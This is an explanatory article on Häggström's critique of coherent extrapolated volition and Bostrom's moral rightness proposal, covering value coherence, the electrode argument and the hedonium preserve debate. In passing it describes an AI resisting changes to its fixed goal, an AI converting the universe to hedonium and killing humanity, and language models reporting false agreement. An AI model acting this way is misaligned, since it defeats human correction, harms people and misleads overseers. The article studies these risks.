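# Olle Häggström's critique of coherent extrapolated volition and indirect normativity, in Here Be Dragons and related writings

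## What CEV and indirect normativity are, and where Häggström discusses them

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI, one that vastly outperforms people across the whole range of thinking, should be built to do. The AI would pursue what humanity would jointly want if people knew more, thought faster and had reflected longer, to the extent that their wishes agree. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed CEV in 2004, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a prominent place in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom treats CEV as the leading form of indirect normativity, in which the builders give the AI a procedure for finding the right values instead of a list of values.

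Olle Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and the author of *Here Be Dragons* (2016), a book about the possible dangers of scientific progress. He doubts that even a superintelligence can make human values coherent, or that there is a moral truth for an AI to find.

### Why a list of values is dangerous

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the orthogonality thesis, with some caveats, as the claim that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. If that is right, making a machine more intelligent does not make its goals decent, so somebody has to choose them.

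Bostrom objects to writing down what people care about as a machine's goal, because a very capable machine may satisfy the words of the goal in a way its programmers never intended. He calls this perverse instantiation (pages 120–122 of his book, according to the EA Forum entry *Perverse instantiation*). His best-known example is the goal "make us smile". As Häggström (2014) retells it in *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, the AI might paralyse our facial muscles so that we smile endlessly, whatever our mood. In her reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace adds that the AI could alter our neurochemicals instead, so forbidding it to tamper with muscles would not be enough. The machine does exactly what the goal requires, but according to Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Bostrom considers the fault to be that it violates the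 designers' intentions.

The smile example appeared before Bostrom's book, in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which imagines an AI trained to make humans smile that ends up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky also explained why a more careful list of values would still fail. Suppose that everything people value is a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, with a term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Programmers who believe in ten great moral principles give the AI rough copies of the first ten terms, V₁ to V₁₀. Some of the copies will be slightly wrong, but Yudkowsky considers it a bigger problem that the AI gives no weight to U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. It might protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty, because liberty was not on the list. Yudkowsky grants that human minds do not really run on utility functions, so the sum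 is only an illustration.

People disagree about how much damage a small omission would do. Another of Grace's guides, *Superintelligence 14*, compares a nearly correct specification of value to a phone number with one wrong digit, and notes that the comparison is controversial. The dispute matters because if a nearly right list of values produced a nearly right future, a careful committee could write the list, and there would be little need for a more elaborate method.

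Indirect normativity is more elaborate. The builders tell the AI how to identify the right values, and its superior intelligence works out what they are, a task the builders would have botched by writing a list. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* defines the term with the example of pointing the AI at what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The builders still have to specify a starting procedure, which Yudkowsky insists must be well defined in an engineering sense and good enough to answer extremely complex questions. His later restatement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, makes the same demand. Nobody can just tell an AI to compute what is "right" without supplying a question it can compute.

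### The proposal clause by clause

Yudkowsky starts with the example of a man called Fred, who faces two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a plain sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. Extrapolation is the step from the wish Fred has to the wish he would have under better conditions. In this example the step is so short that it is easy to miss. An AI would extrapolate much further, using a detailed model of a person's mind and everything else it knew.

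The definition itself is a single sentence, which Yudkowsky admits is poetic. He glosses it phrase by phrase:

- Our wish if we "knew more" corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the boxes.
- If we "thought faster" corrects poor planning. Someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to cover thinking smarter as well.
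- If we "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people disown. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts others, but the real cause is hatred, and Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill. With less hatred in him he would be horrified at the plan, so the plan is no part of his volition.
- If we "had grown up farther together" rules out extrapolating the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell. The AI has to model how people influence one another, including the social forces that make them nicer.
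- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" tells the AI to leave options open where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" concerns disagreement. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, confused one held by 60%.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" restricts the input to the desires and traits that a person would want the procedure to take into account.
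- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite itself, or to replace itself entirely.

Yudkowsky uses "cohere" in a less usual sense. In his paper, coherence is chiefly strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, which is close to what others would call convergence. He uses a separate word, "muddle", for contradiction, and his example is a person who would not want a banana if he got one and would complain indignantly if he did not. In the more usual sense, a set of values is coherent if someone can hold all of them together without contradiction. Häggström doubts that human values can be coherent in this sense.

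Yudkowsky originally wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent things than to bring them about, especially when the agreement came from versions of ourselves too remote to understand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would set enormous value on cheesecake, for no reason we can grasp. He writes that this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Before the paper was finished he had demoted these rules. They might suit a pleasant world to live in, but including them in the starting procedure could make that procedure's mistakes too hard to undo, because every correction would need a compromise. He left both versions in the text to show that he was still working on the problem. The revision fits his view of CEV as an "initial dynamic" for finding out what arrangement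 people would want, which might be nothing like CEV.

Yudkowsky's later text on Arbital describes CEV more plainly. A CEV-based AI does what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It acts on these wishes only where most people would predictably want the same things. If nearly everyone would agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but they would never agree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. Yudkowsky also warns against making CEV the target for anyone's first advanced AI. He suggests building a more limited AI first, whose makers could agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards.

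### Bostrom's case for CEV

Häggström describes CEV as the indirect method that Bostrom "seems most inclined to tentatively endorse". Bostrom's reasons follow Yudkowsky's closely.

One argument for CEV is that it allows for moral growth. Yudkowsky recalls how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and asks which of our own ordinary practices will look as wrong to our descendants, suggesting keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Writing today's values into a machine would preserve our current moral errors. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Letting the machine's values drift would not have solved the problem, since a change need not be an improvement. Under CEV, a change counts as progress if it comes from learning facts, weighing more arguments or understanding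 oneself better. It is an empirical assumption that this process would also make people kinder. Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolation brings out the light in human nature, but added that he was "not sure about this part."

A related fear is that the programmers' errors will be locked in. An AI with a fixed goal has a strong reason to stop people from changing that goal, so a mistake in the first version could last forever. Under CEV, the AI looks ahead for outcomes people would come to regret, and "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." If our extrapolated selves did not want an AI to act on their wishes at all, the system would replace itself with something else or shut down in an orderly way. This assumes that the first version extrapolates well enough to detect the regret, and Yudkowsky says he would not trust any design until he saw it work.

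Bostrom's remaining reason is political. If whoever builds the first superintelligence chooses its values, every faction has a motive to be first or to stop the others. CEV gives them less to fight over. Arbital offers the analogy of two physicists who disagree about whether the mass of the electron is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ or 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure, or with a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹. But they could agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence, because each expects to be proved right. Rival moral camps might likewise accept CEV, at least until they learned its result.

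The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an electron has one mass, while rival camps may still want different things after any amount of reflection. Somebody then has to choose a rule for combining their wishes, and the choice can matter enormously. One candidate is Bostrom's "parliamentary model", a scheme for bargaining between ethical theories. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to starting the bargaining from a lottery in which everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator, and concluded that this starting point is unacceptable. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everybody else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would create heaven, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the majority, which is worse than nothing. They would do better to give the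 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to create hell. The example gives the factions something to fight over again, though it does not refute CEV.

### Where Häggström takes it up

Häggström reviewed *Superintelligence* for the Swedish magazine *Axess* in 2014, posted an English translation on his blog on 10 September, and followed it with a five-part series of further comments. Part I, dated 12 September, is about CEV. He calls it an interesting idea that deserves more thought, but suggests that because we need something to strive for, human values may contain a contradiction that no amount of extrapolation could remove. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014), posted a day later, discusses the moral rightness proposal, Bostrom's option of having the AI find out what is objectively morally right and do it. In a footnote to this post, Häggström says he is inclined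 to believe there is no objective morality. In another, he calls the orthogonality thesis plausible but unproved.

Häggström read this literature without hostility. In a post from the month before *Here Be Dragons* came out, he ranked Yudkowsky among the most important thinkers on the future of AI (Häggström, 2015).

Oxford University Press lists the book's ten chapters on its website. Chapter 4, "Computer revolution", covers AI and includes section 4.5, "The goals of a superintelligent machine", at about pages 114–116. The last chapter, "What do we want and what should we do?", discusses ethics on pages 226–228. In *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, Häggström (2020) names the book as one of the places where he had discussed the theory of final and instrumental goals developed by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In a September 2018 post, he wrote that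 two papers were cornerstones of section 4.5: Omohundro's on the basic drives of AI systems and one by the physicist Max Tegmark on friendly AI. Neither those posts nor the reviews of the book cite a page in it on CEV or indirect normativity, so the argument against CEV can be confidently attributed only to the 2014 post.

The reviewers showed no interest in the subject. Bergström (2016), in the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, presents the book as a study of existential risks, dangers that could threaten humanity as a whole, and does not mention CEV. Karlsson, a much less friendly critic, reviewed the book in instalments on the sceptics' website Debunking Denialism. *Harbingers of Doom Part III Luddism and Computational Eschatology* (2016), the instalment on the AI chapter, accuses Häggström of flirting with neo-Luddism and replies that the industrial revolution produced no mass unemployment.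 Neither this instalment nor the one on the last chapter mentions CEV.

Anders Sandberg was the person most likely to raise the topic, since he worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and says that the book discusses several of his papers, some of them critically. His review mentions AI once, alongside human enhancement and nanotechnology, and never mentions CEV or indirect normativity. But Sandberg also says that the book aims for scope more than detail, and a reviewer covering climate engineering, doomsday arguments and space colonisation could easily have left out a page on CEV, if there was one.

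## Whether human values can be made coherent

An AI that tried to carry out CEV could run into three problems. One person's values may contradict each other in ways that no amount of reflection can resolve. Different people may still want different things after long reflection. The result may also depend on how the programmers set up the extrapolation, so that one person, extrapolated in two reasonable ways, ends up wanting two different futures. Only the first problem is a failure of coherence in the usual sense. The other two are failures of convergence, which could occur even if each person's values were perfectly consistent.

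In his 2014 argument, Häggström takes it as uncontroversial that human values look incoherent on the surface, and asks whether the incoherence goes deeper. Any value system can be made coherent by changing it enough, but he worries that some systems lose their most central tenets in the process, and that ours may be one of them. The AI could then still produce a consistent set of values, but we would not recognise it as the improved version of our own that CEV is meant to produce.

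### The electrodes and the better futures

Häggström's candidate for such a contradiction begins with a future in which everyone lies permanently in bed on life support. Nobody communicates with anyone else, and electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres give each person the most pleasurable experiences a human brain can have. The argument has four premises:

1. Nearly everyone would find this future unacceptable, because people in it have nothing to strive for and so no meaning in their lives.
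2. An acceptable future must therefore leave people something to strive for, which means that something is missing from it. Call such a future F1.
3. Let F2 be just like F1, except that the missing thing is no longer missing. F2 is better than F1 "almost by definition", because otherwise the thing would not have been worth striving for.
4. If F2 still contains something worth striving for, the same step leads to a better future F3, and so on. The series quickly arrives at the electrodes, or at something equally absurd.

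If all this is right, no future is good enough for our preferences, and even a superintelligence has nothing acceptable to offer us.

Häggström puts premise 4 as a question and says he does not know how serious the problem is. He thinks there may be some gentle way around it, but that our values might contain another contradiction with no way around it. This would spoil CEV and perhaps any other serious plan for a long-term future that suits our values, with or without a superintelligence. He gives no example of such a contradiction, so the possibility is hard to assess. His wider point, that the problem would not be limited to CEV, is easier to accept. A committee that wrote its own list of values for the AI would put the same contradiction into the list, so the argument is no reason to prefer a list to CEV.

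In a footnote, Häggström jokingly applies the idea to the problem of evil. God could not choose the electrodes, because they would rob our lives of meaning, but in any lesser world people would feel every dip in their well-being as suffering and blame him for it. Häggström then points out that God could have limited suffering to the level of a dust speck in the eye, but instead chose the Holocaust and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. This slightly weakens the main argument, because if a world whose worst evil is a dust speck would be so much better than ours, a superintelligence could still improve our lives, even if people in that world would still complain.

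### A cycle, or a series with no best member

The four premises together describe a cycle. F1 is better than the electrodes, F2 is better than F1, F3 is better than F2, and, if the series leads back to the electrodes, the electrodes are better than F3. Someone with these preferences would always want to exchange the future they had for another. No ranking of the futures can satisfy all the preferences, so this would be a real contradiction.

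A series with no best member is much less troublesome. Suppose the futures are worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Each is better than the one before and none is the best, but the preferences are consistent, and an AI that stopped at the tenth future would have secured more than 99.9% of the available value. Häggström's conclusion that no future is good enough would follow here only if "good enough" meant "best". Each future could even be better than the last and closer to the electrodes, without anyone having to prefer the electrodes themselves.

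So the argument works only if the series reaches the electrodes after a finite number of steps. The last step then takes people from a future with one thing left to strive for to a future with nothing left. By premise 3 this is an improvement, and by premise 1 the result is unacceptable. We must therefore reject one of the two premises, and premise 3 looks weaker.

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument can fail. Let d be the share of a person's wants that are unmet, and let the value of the person's life be d(1 − d). The factor d stands for what is left to strive for and 1 − d for what the person already has, so a life that lacks either is worth nothing. When d is 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the value is 0.16, 0.25, 0.16 and 0. Going from 0.8 to 0.5 makes the life better, as premise 3 requires. Below 0.5, satisfying each further want makes it worse, and complete satisfaction is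 worth nothing, as premise 1 requires. These values are coherent, and the best future under them is the one where d = 0.5. The example doesn't depend on anyone believing the formula, only on it being possible for a person to want some striving and some having.

Even in the best future, half of the person's wants are unmet, and the person may resent an AI that could satisfy them but does not. It is also a loss to give up the rule that whatever is worth wanting is better to have than not. But people who do crosswords and refuse to look at the answers already break that rule, so it is probably not one of the central tenets Häggström worries about losing.

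A separate problem with premise 4 is that the electrodes satisfy only the want for pleasure. Most people also want to have friends, know the truth and do things themselves, and satisfying any of these wants would take them further from the beds. Since Häggström's scene rules out all contact between people, loneliness may explain some of the revulsion he attributes to having nothing to strive for. He allows that the series could end in something other than electrodes, and a sociable paradise where nobody needs to do anything might also be meaningless, but it is much less obvious that nearly everyone would refuse it.

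### What readers replied

The first commenter on the post, writing in Swedish, suggested that what is good for us is the whole sequence of thinking through our goals, finding some of them worthwhile, working out how to reach them, overcoming unexpected obstacles, succeeding, and reflecting on how we have grown. If so, giving people the missing thing would cut out most of what was good, and F2 need not be better than F1. The commenter counts this among objective list theories, on which some things are good for a person regardless of how much pleasure they bring. Such theories also allow that a life that starts badly and improves is better than an equally happy one that starts well and declines.

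The commenter also acknowledged that the more complicated a theory of the good becomes, the harder it is to get an AI to act on it without perverse instantiation. That is a reason to be pessimistic about writing the theory down, which if anything favors trying an indirect method such as CEV.

Katja Grace gave the argument a wider audience in February 2015, when her online reading group on *Superintelligence* reached the pages on CEV. She quoted the passage at length and presented it as an example of a common concern. One participant replied that Häggström uses "better" in two senses: F1 is better than the electrodes because it leaves more to strive for, and F2 is better than F1 because it leaves less. This explains well what goes wrong with "almost by definition", and the formula d(1 − d) is one way to put both senses on a single scale. Another participant thought that an AI could simply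 act on contradictory values if we put up with an occasional miscalculation. But if preferences really run in a cycle, there is no correct answer for the AI to miscalculate.

People may have no single scale on which to weigh striving against having. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models an agent that treats its options and values as open to refinement, and proves that refinement can resolve dilemmas between values that have no common measure, without inventing one. In Häggström's example, a person might split "having what I wanted" into "having earned it" and "having been given it", and find that only one of them had ever mattered. The theorem does not guarantee that every dilemma can be resolved this way. The model also assumes that reflection takes the agent almost no time or effort, which is more realistic for a superintelligence than for a human.

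In his review of *Here Be Dragons*, Bergström finds it very doubtful that ordinary intelligent people have any final goals. If they do, he thinks, they can change them in more or less any way and hardly keep them constant over time. He is contrasting people with machines here, not discussing CEV. If he is right, there may be no fixed set of human final goals that could contradict each other. This would not help a defender of CEV much, because the AI would also have less to extrapolate from and might get different answers from the same person in different years.

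*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) presents the inconsistency of human values as "not a bug, but a feature". On this account, evolution gave us varied values for different kinds of challenge, which help us cope with situations that no amount of intelligence could have predicted. An AI that reduced these values to a single utility function might remove something people need. This supports Häggström's general claim, that making values coherent can mean losing something valuable, better than his own example does. But values that respond to different situations contradict each other only if they require incompatible things in the same situation, so someone who wants company in the evening and solitude the next morning is not being inconsistent.

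### What Yudkowsky's AI would do with incoherent wishes

Ten years before Häggström's post, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that extrapolating human wishes would produce nothing coherent. At the end of his 2004 paper, he writes that the AI does not force individual wishes to cohere. It tries to find out what humanity wants, and it may find that there is nothing humanity can be said to want.

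If the AI found no coherent answer at first, Yudkowsky would let it try a few variations before giving up. It could extrapolate people a shorter or longer way from their present selves and perform the steps in either of two orders. It should look only for coherence and accept a satisfactory result rather than search for the best one. A "Last Judge", a person with the power to stop everything, would then check that the answer made sense. Yudkowsky's general rule is that an AI facing too much chaos should not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. Chaos increases with "muddle" (his word for self-contradiction) and "spread" (wishes that are too unpredictable to extrapolate).

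If Häggström is right about human values, a CEV that worked as Yudkowsky intended would end in a shutdown rather than a catastrophe. Humanity would be no worse off but would still need a plan.

Yudkowsky also asked less of CEV than Häggström's argument supposes. He guessed that we would want "emergency first aid" from it, and that it should look for a solution acceptable across the range of things people might come to want. He imagined it setting a few background rules for the world instead of optimising the details of individual lives. Such an AI does not have to supply everything people lack. If they want something to strive for, it takes that wish into account and can leave things undone.

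Yudkowsky handles disagreement between people by having the AI leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. He expected a good deal of agreement, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, bad reasoning or impulses that people would disown. He also thought that love adds up in a way that hatred does not. In his example, the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, whereas those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who love everyone, reinforce each other like the photons in a laser. This is more a metaphor than an argument, since hatred also adds up when a majority shares a target. Yudkowsky knew this, and called it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the remaining 20%.

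Häggström grants that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard. He would accept this ("okay. Whatever", he writes) provided that we end up in a nice place to live. But he has no guarantee that every end point is nice, and he admits that CEV would fail as a solution if the end points differed too much.

### Would reflection bring people together?

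Recent work is mostly less hopeful than Yudkowsky was. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how likely the future is to go nearly as well as it could, argues that present moral agreement offers little reassurance. People with very different outlooks agree that health and wealth are good because both are useful for almost any purpose, but this agreement runs out as technology gives us more power to shape lives. A life optimised for pleasure might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left in it. A life optimised for satisfying preferences would look nothing like that, so supporters of the two ideals would disagree about Häggström's electrodes.

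The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whatever directions they took. After a hundred miles they may be very far apart, and humanity has so far walked about ten metres. Some of our present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

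If there is no moral truth for people to converge on, Forethought thinks they face too many open choices to end up with the same values. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. People must also choose how to reflect, which includes deciding how to resolve contradictions among their preferences, whether they care about consistency at all, how much to trust their intuitions, and how far they are willing to move from their present views.

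These choices connect the problem of method with the problem of coherence. A person who really holds all of Häggström's premises could become consistent by dropping premise 3 and accepting that some wants are better left unmet, or by dropping premise 1 and accepting the electrodes. Both repairs are logically sound, but they lead to opposite futures. The programmers' choice of how the AI should resolve contradictions would then decide between them, and CEV was supposed to take that kind of influence away from the programmers.

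Forethought's argument rests on plausibility, since no one has observed a population reflecting for a million years. It also concerns agreement on a nearly perfect future, which is a very small target. People could fail to agree on such a future and still agree that they do not want to be turned into paperclips. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) had already warned against assuming that CEV requires or would produce complete agreement on every issue.

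People who continue to disagree can sometimes trade. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wants. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* proves that refining the two sides' values can turn a zero-sum conflict into one where both can gain. Trade can't resolve a contradiction within one person's values, though, because someone with cyclic preferences will accept a bargain and then want to swap it for another.

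*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) rejects the idea of hidden agreement altogether, and uses CEV as its example of the belief that a coherent set of values exists for us to discover. The paper grants that careful versions of CEV admit enormous uncertainty about what those values are, but objects that they still give the unknown result precedence. Yudkowsky had denied that CEV has any moral authority, and said he felt no obligation to change his mind if it disagreed with him. But the AI would still act on the result, so the objection mostly stands.

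*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also finds the framing of CEV not very useful. It describes a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist discover that they share an extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's more modest 2004 version, the al-Qaeda programmers agree with him about a procedure, partly because they expect it to lead everyone to Islam. He says he does not know whether two such projects would have anything left to fight over.

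A more practical danger is that an AI reports agreement where there is none. *Justice After Identity* (2026) raises this concern about today's language models, which may produce polished reconciliations of views that remain opposed. A single moderate answer can hide that people's judgments fall into clusters based on incompatible values. Yudkowsky forbade his AI to force an answer, but a Last Judge who saw only a smooth, sensible summary might not notice that the AI had forced one.

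Some recent proposals do without a single extrapolated will. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, call for AI that helps people flourish without imposing one ideal of the good life, and want users and communities to decide what it should help them towards. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree with Yudkowsky that an AI should aim at something better than the preferences people reveal. They object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because it still defines what is correct as what humanity would want. They propose instead a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they argue almost any set of goals needs to succeed. If idealised humanity approved of benevolent deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people, but theirs would not. This minimum standard avoids Häggström's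 contradiction, but only because it leaves open which future to aim for.

### Häggström since 2014

Häggström's later writing on AI mostly addresses other questions. His article *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* examines a theory of what goals machines will have. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) says that an advanced AI needs goals aligned with human values, "or whatever values it is we want it to pursue", and that nobody has presented a convincing plan for achieving this. In describing this problem, he does not ask whether the values are coherent. None of his posts in the newsletter *Crunch Time for Humanity* between April and July 2026 has CEV in its title.

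A LessWrong comment by Häggström suggests why he may have lost interest in the question. He writes that his concern about AI used to have a utopian component, but that he now expects advanced AI much sooner and worries mainly about whether he, his loved ones and the rest of the eight billion people alive today will survive into the 2030s and 2040s.

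## Letting the AI find out what is morally right

Bostrom's moral rightness proposal would give an AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leave it to find out what that is. He introduces it on page 217 of *Superintelligence*, in the chapter *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, just after his discussion of CEV. Both are forms of indirect normativity, but CEV bases the AI's actions on what people would want after ideal reflection, so the AI would do something cruel if idealised humanity agreed on it. An AI following the moral rightness proposal would do what it concluded was right, even if nobody would ever want it.

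Bostrom sees several advantages in an AI that aims at moral truth, since its builders avoid decisions that CEV would require of them. The builders of a CEV-based AI have to decide how much agreement it needs before acting, how easily a majority can overrule a minority, and in what social setting the extrapolated people are supposed to have grown up. They also have to decide whose wishes count, which is hard to settle for embryos, the dead, animals and digital minds. If only living adults count and the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could block any protection for animals.

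The obvious disadvantage is that philosophers have never agreed on what "morally right" means. Bostrom doubts that this makes the proposal much worse than CEV, since nobody can write "the people we wished we were" in code either. He suggests that the AI could first learn human language well enough to grasp what people mean by "morally right". In an endnote he adds that it could reverse-engineer the brain's moral thinking and run a similar process faster, with more accurate information. This is very close to extrapolation, in which people know more and think faster, so the two proposals might often lead to the same result. The results would differ if people, after all that thinking, could see what was right and still not want it.

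### Hedonium and the Milky Way

Bostrom's example of such a case is hedonistic consequentialism, which Häggström calls hedonistic utilitarianism. On this theory, an action is right only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that knew the theory was true might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die, losing the much longer and richer lives that a friendly superintelligence could have given us.

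Bostrom considers a milder goal, under which the AI chooses the morally permissible action that humanity's CEV would prefer. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, this leaves plenty of room for human wishes. But if hedonistic consequentialism is correct, only the best action is permissible, so the AI would make hedonium anyway.

Bostrom then proposes a compromise in which the AI devotes almost everything, about a hundred billion galaxies, to pleasure. It sets aside a small preserve, say the Milky Way, for humans, animals and their descendants, where civilisations could thrive for billions of years. Bostrom is inclined to prefer this option. He accepts that someone who prefers it does not put morality first unconditionally, but he calls the preference "consistent with placing great weight on morality."

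### Häggström's objection

In part II of his 2014 series, Häggström writes, "What? Is it?" He imagines Bostrom finishing the programming and choosing between a universe made entirely of hedonium and one with the preserve. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so Häggström considers the hedonium in other galaxies irrelevant to judging it. He supposes that 10²⁴ sentient beings might thrive in the preserve for trillions of years, but that 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have lived there for a comparable time. For every being in the preserve, 10²¹ happier ones would never exist. He asks whether choosing the preserve would not dwarf every other immoral act on our planet by many orders of magnitude.

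Bostrom wrote that the compromise secures a nearly equal good "in fractional terms". In a footnote, Häggström suggests that this reasoning may be as misguided as justifying a murder by pointing out that more than seven billion other people are still alive and well.

In another footnote, Häggström says that he shares Bostrom's intuitive preference for the preserve, does not know what he would do in such extreme circumstances, and might be seduced by the fractional argument too. He objects only to the claim that the choice is consistent with placing great weight on morality. He seems to have been similarly torn in *Here Be Dragons*. According to Bergström, he appears to accept there that humanity should spend nearly everything it can on preventing its own extinction, for the sake of the vast numbers who could live later, but he also resists that conclusion (page 241).

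If hedonistic consequentialism is true, the preserve is wrong by definition. Bostrom does not deny this, and the remaining dispute is about how wrong it is.

### Two ways of counting the loss

If each galaxy could hold 10⁴⁵ hedonium beings, the accessible universe, with its hundred billion (10¹¹) galaxies, could hold about 10⁵⁶. Keeping one galaxy would then mean about 10⁴⁵ fewer happy lives, or one part in 10¹¹ of the total.

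If we count the lives themselves, we assume that a happy life is worth the same however many others there are, and that failing to create one is a loss. Someone who chooses the preserve must then value each being in it more than 10²¹ times as highly as each being in the hedonium, and that is hard to describe as giving morality great weight. Bostrom can't easily reject these assumptions here, because they are part of the theory he supposes is true.

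Counting in fractions assumes that we should score a future by how close it comes to the best available one. Let the moral score be 1 if every galaxy becomes hedonium and 0 if none does. Let the score for human interests be 0 if we all die and 0.9 if we get the preserve. Someone who gives morality a weight of w and human interests a weight of 1 − w scores the all-hedonium future at w and the preserve at w(1 − 10⁻¹¹) + 0.9(1 − w). The preserve scores higher unless w is within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1. A person could give morality 99.9999% of the weight and still choose the preserve, so in this sense Bostrom's claim is correct.

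The drawback is that the score depends on galaxies the choice does not affect. If there were only two galaxies, keeping one would sacrifice half the available pleasure and look outrageous. With a hundred billion more galaxies, keeping one looks trivial, although it prevents the same 10⁴⁵ lives. Häggström's murder comparison makes this point well, and he has the better argument if the question is how much harm the act does.

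The fraction is more useful for measuring how much someone has given up for morality. A woman with a hundred billion dollars who gives away all but one dollar plainly cares about charity, even if the last dollar would also have done some good. Häggström's programmer cannot keep every galaxy for humanity. If that were possible, choosing the preserve would be an enormous sacrifice.

A murder victim also exists and loses a life, whereas the 10⁴⁵ never come into existence. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss the "person-affecting" principle that morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. On that principle, the preserve wrongs nobody, while the programmer who chooses hedonium kills everyone. But they point out that a strict version would leave us with no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.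 Anyone who defends the preserve this way is also no longer assuming that hedonistic consequentialism is true.

### Replies to Häggström

The most direct reply came from the online reading group on Bostrom's book. Katja Grace (2015) reprinted Häggström's objection in *Superintelligence 24*, and the participant diegocaleiro wrote of being "mildly shocked" by it. Humanity would have succeeded at a fantastically difficult project and filled more than 99.9% of the universe with good, diegocaleiro objected, and Häggström would call us monsters for wanting one small galaxy. diegocaleiro also argued that if the universe is infinite, adding a finite amount of pleasure makes no moral difference. Another participant, LawrenceC, asked whether any finite action would then matter, and diegocaleiro agreed that none would, at least for moralities that add up value. The argument from infinity is therefore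 a poor defence of the preserve, since it would equally excuse an ordinary murder.

A better argument in the same comment is that we are more likely to build the AI correctly if our descendants let us have some of our galaxy's resources. Bostrom says something similar on page 220, that if the morally best proposal has no chance of being carried out, it may be morally better to promote one that is nearly as good and has a real chance. The argument works even if we count lives. A plan for total conversion with probability p of success is worth p × 10⁵⁶, and a plan with the preserve and probability q of success is worth q × (10⁵⁶ − 10⁴⁵). The second is better if q exceeds p by more than about one part in 10¹¹. Since people would presumably resist a plan to kill them all, the difference would easily be larger than that.

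This argument doesn't apply in Häggström's thought experiment, because his programmer is at the last step and has nobody left to persuade. The programmer might have promised humanity the Milky Way in return for its cooperation, but under hedonistic consequentialism a promise has no moral weight of its own, and breaking this one would produce more pleasure.

Bostrom comes closest to an answer in his essay with Shulman on "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. For a utilitarian maximizing total well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as the best option. For ordinary humans, it may be more than 90% as good as having everything, because the wealth involved is so vast.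 Both sides therefore have reason to agree on the split before anyone knows who will prevail, and it also hedges against moral error. The human share is ten million times larger than one galaxy in a hundred billion, but the reasoning is the same.

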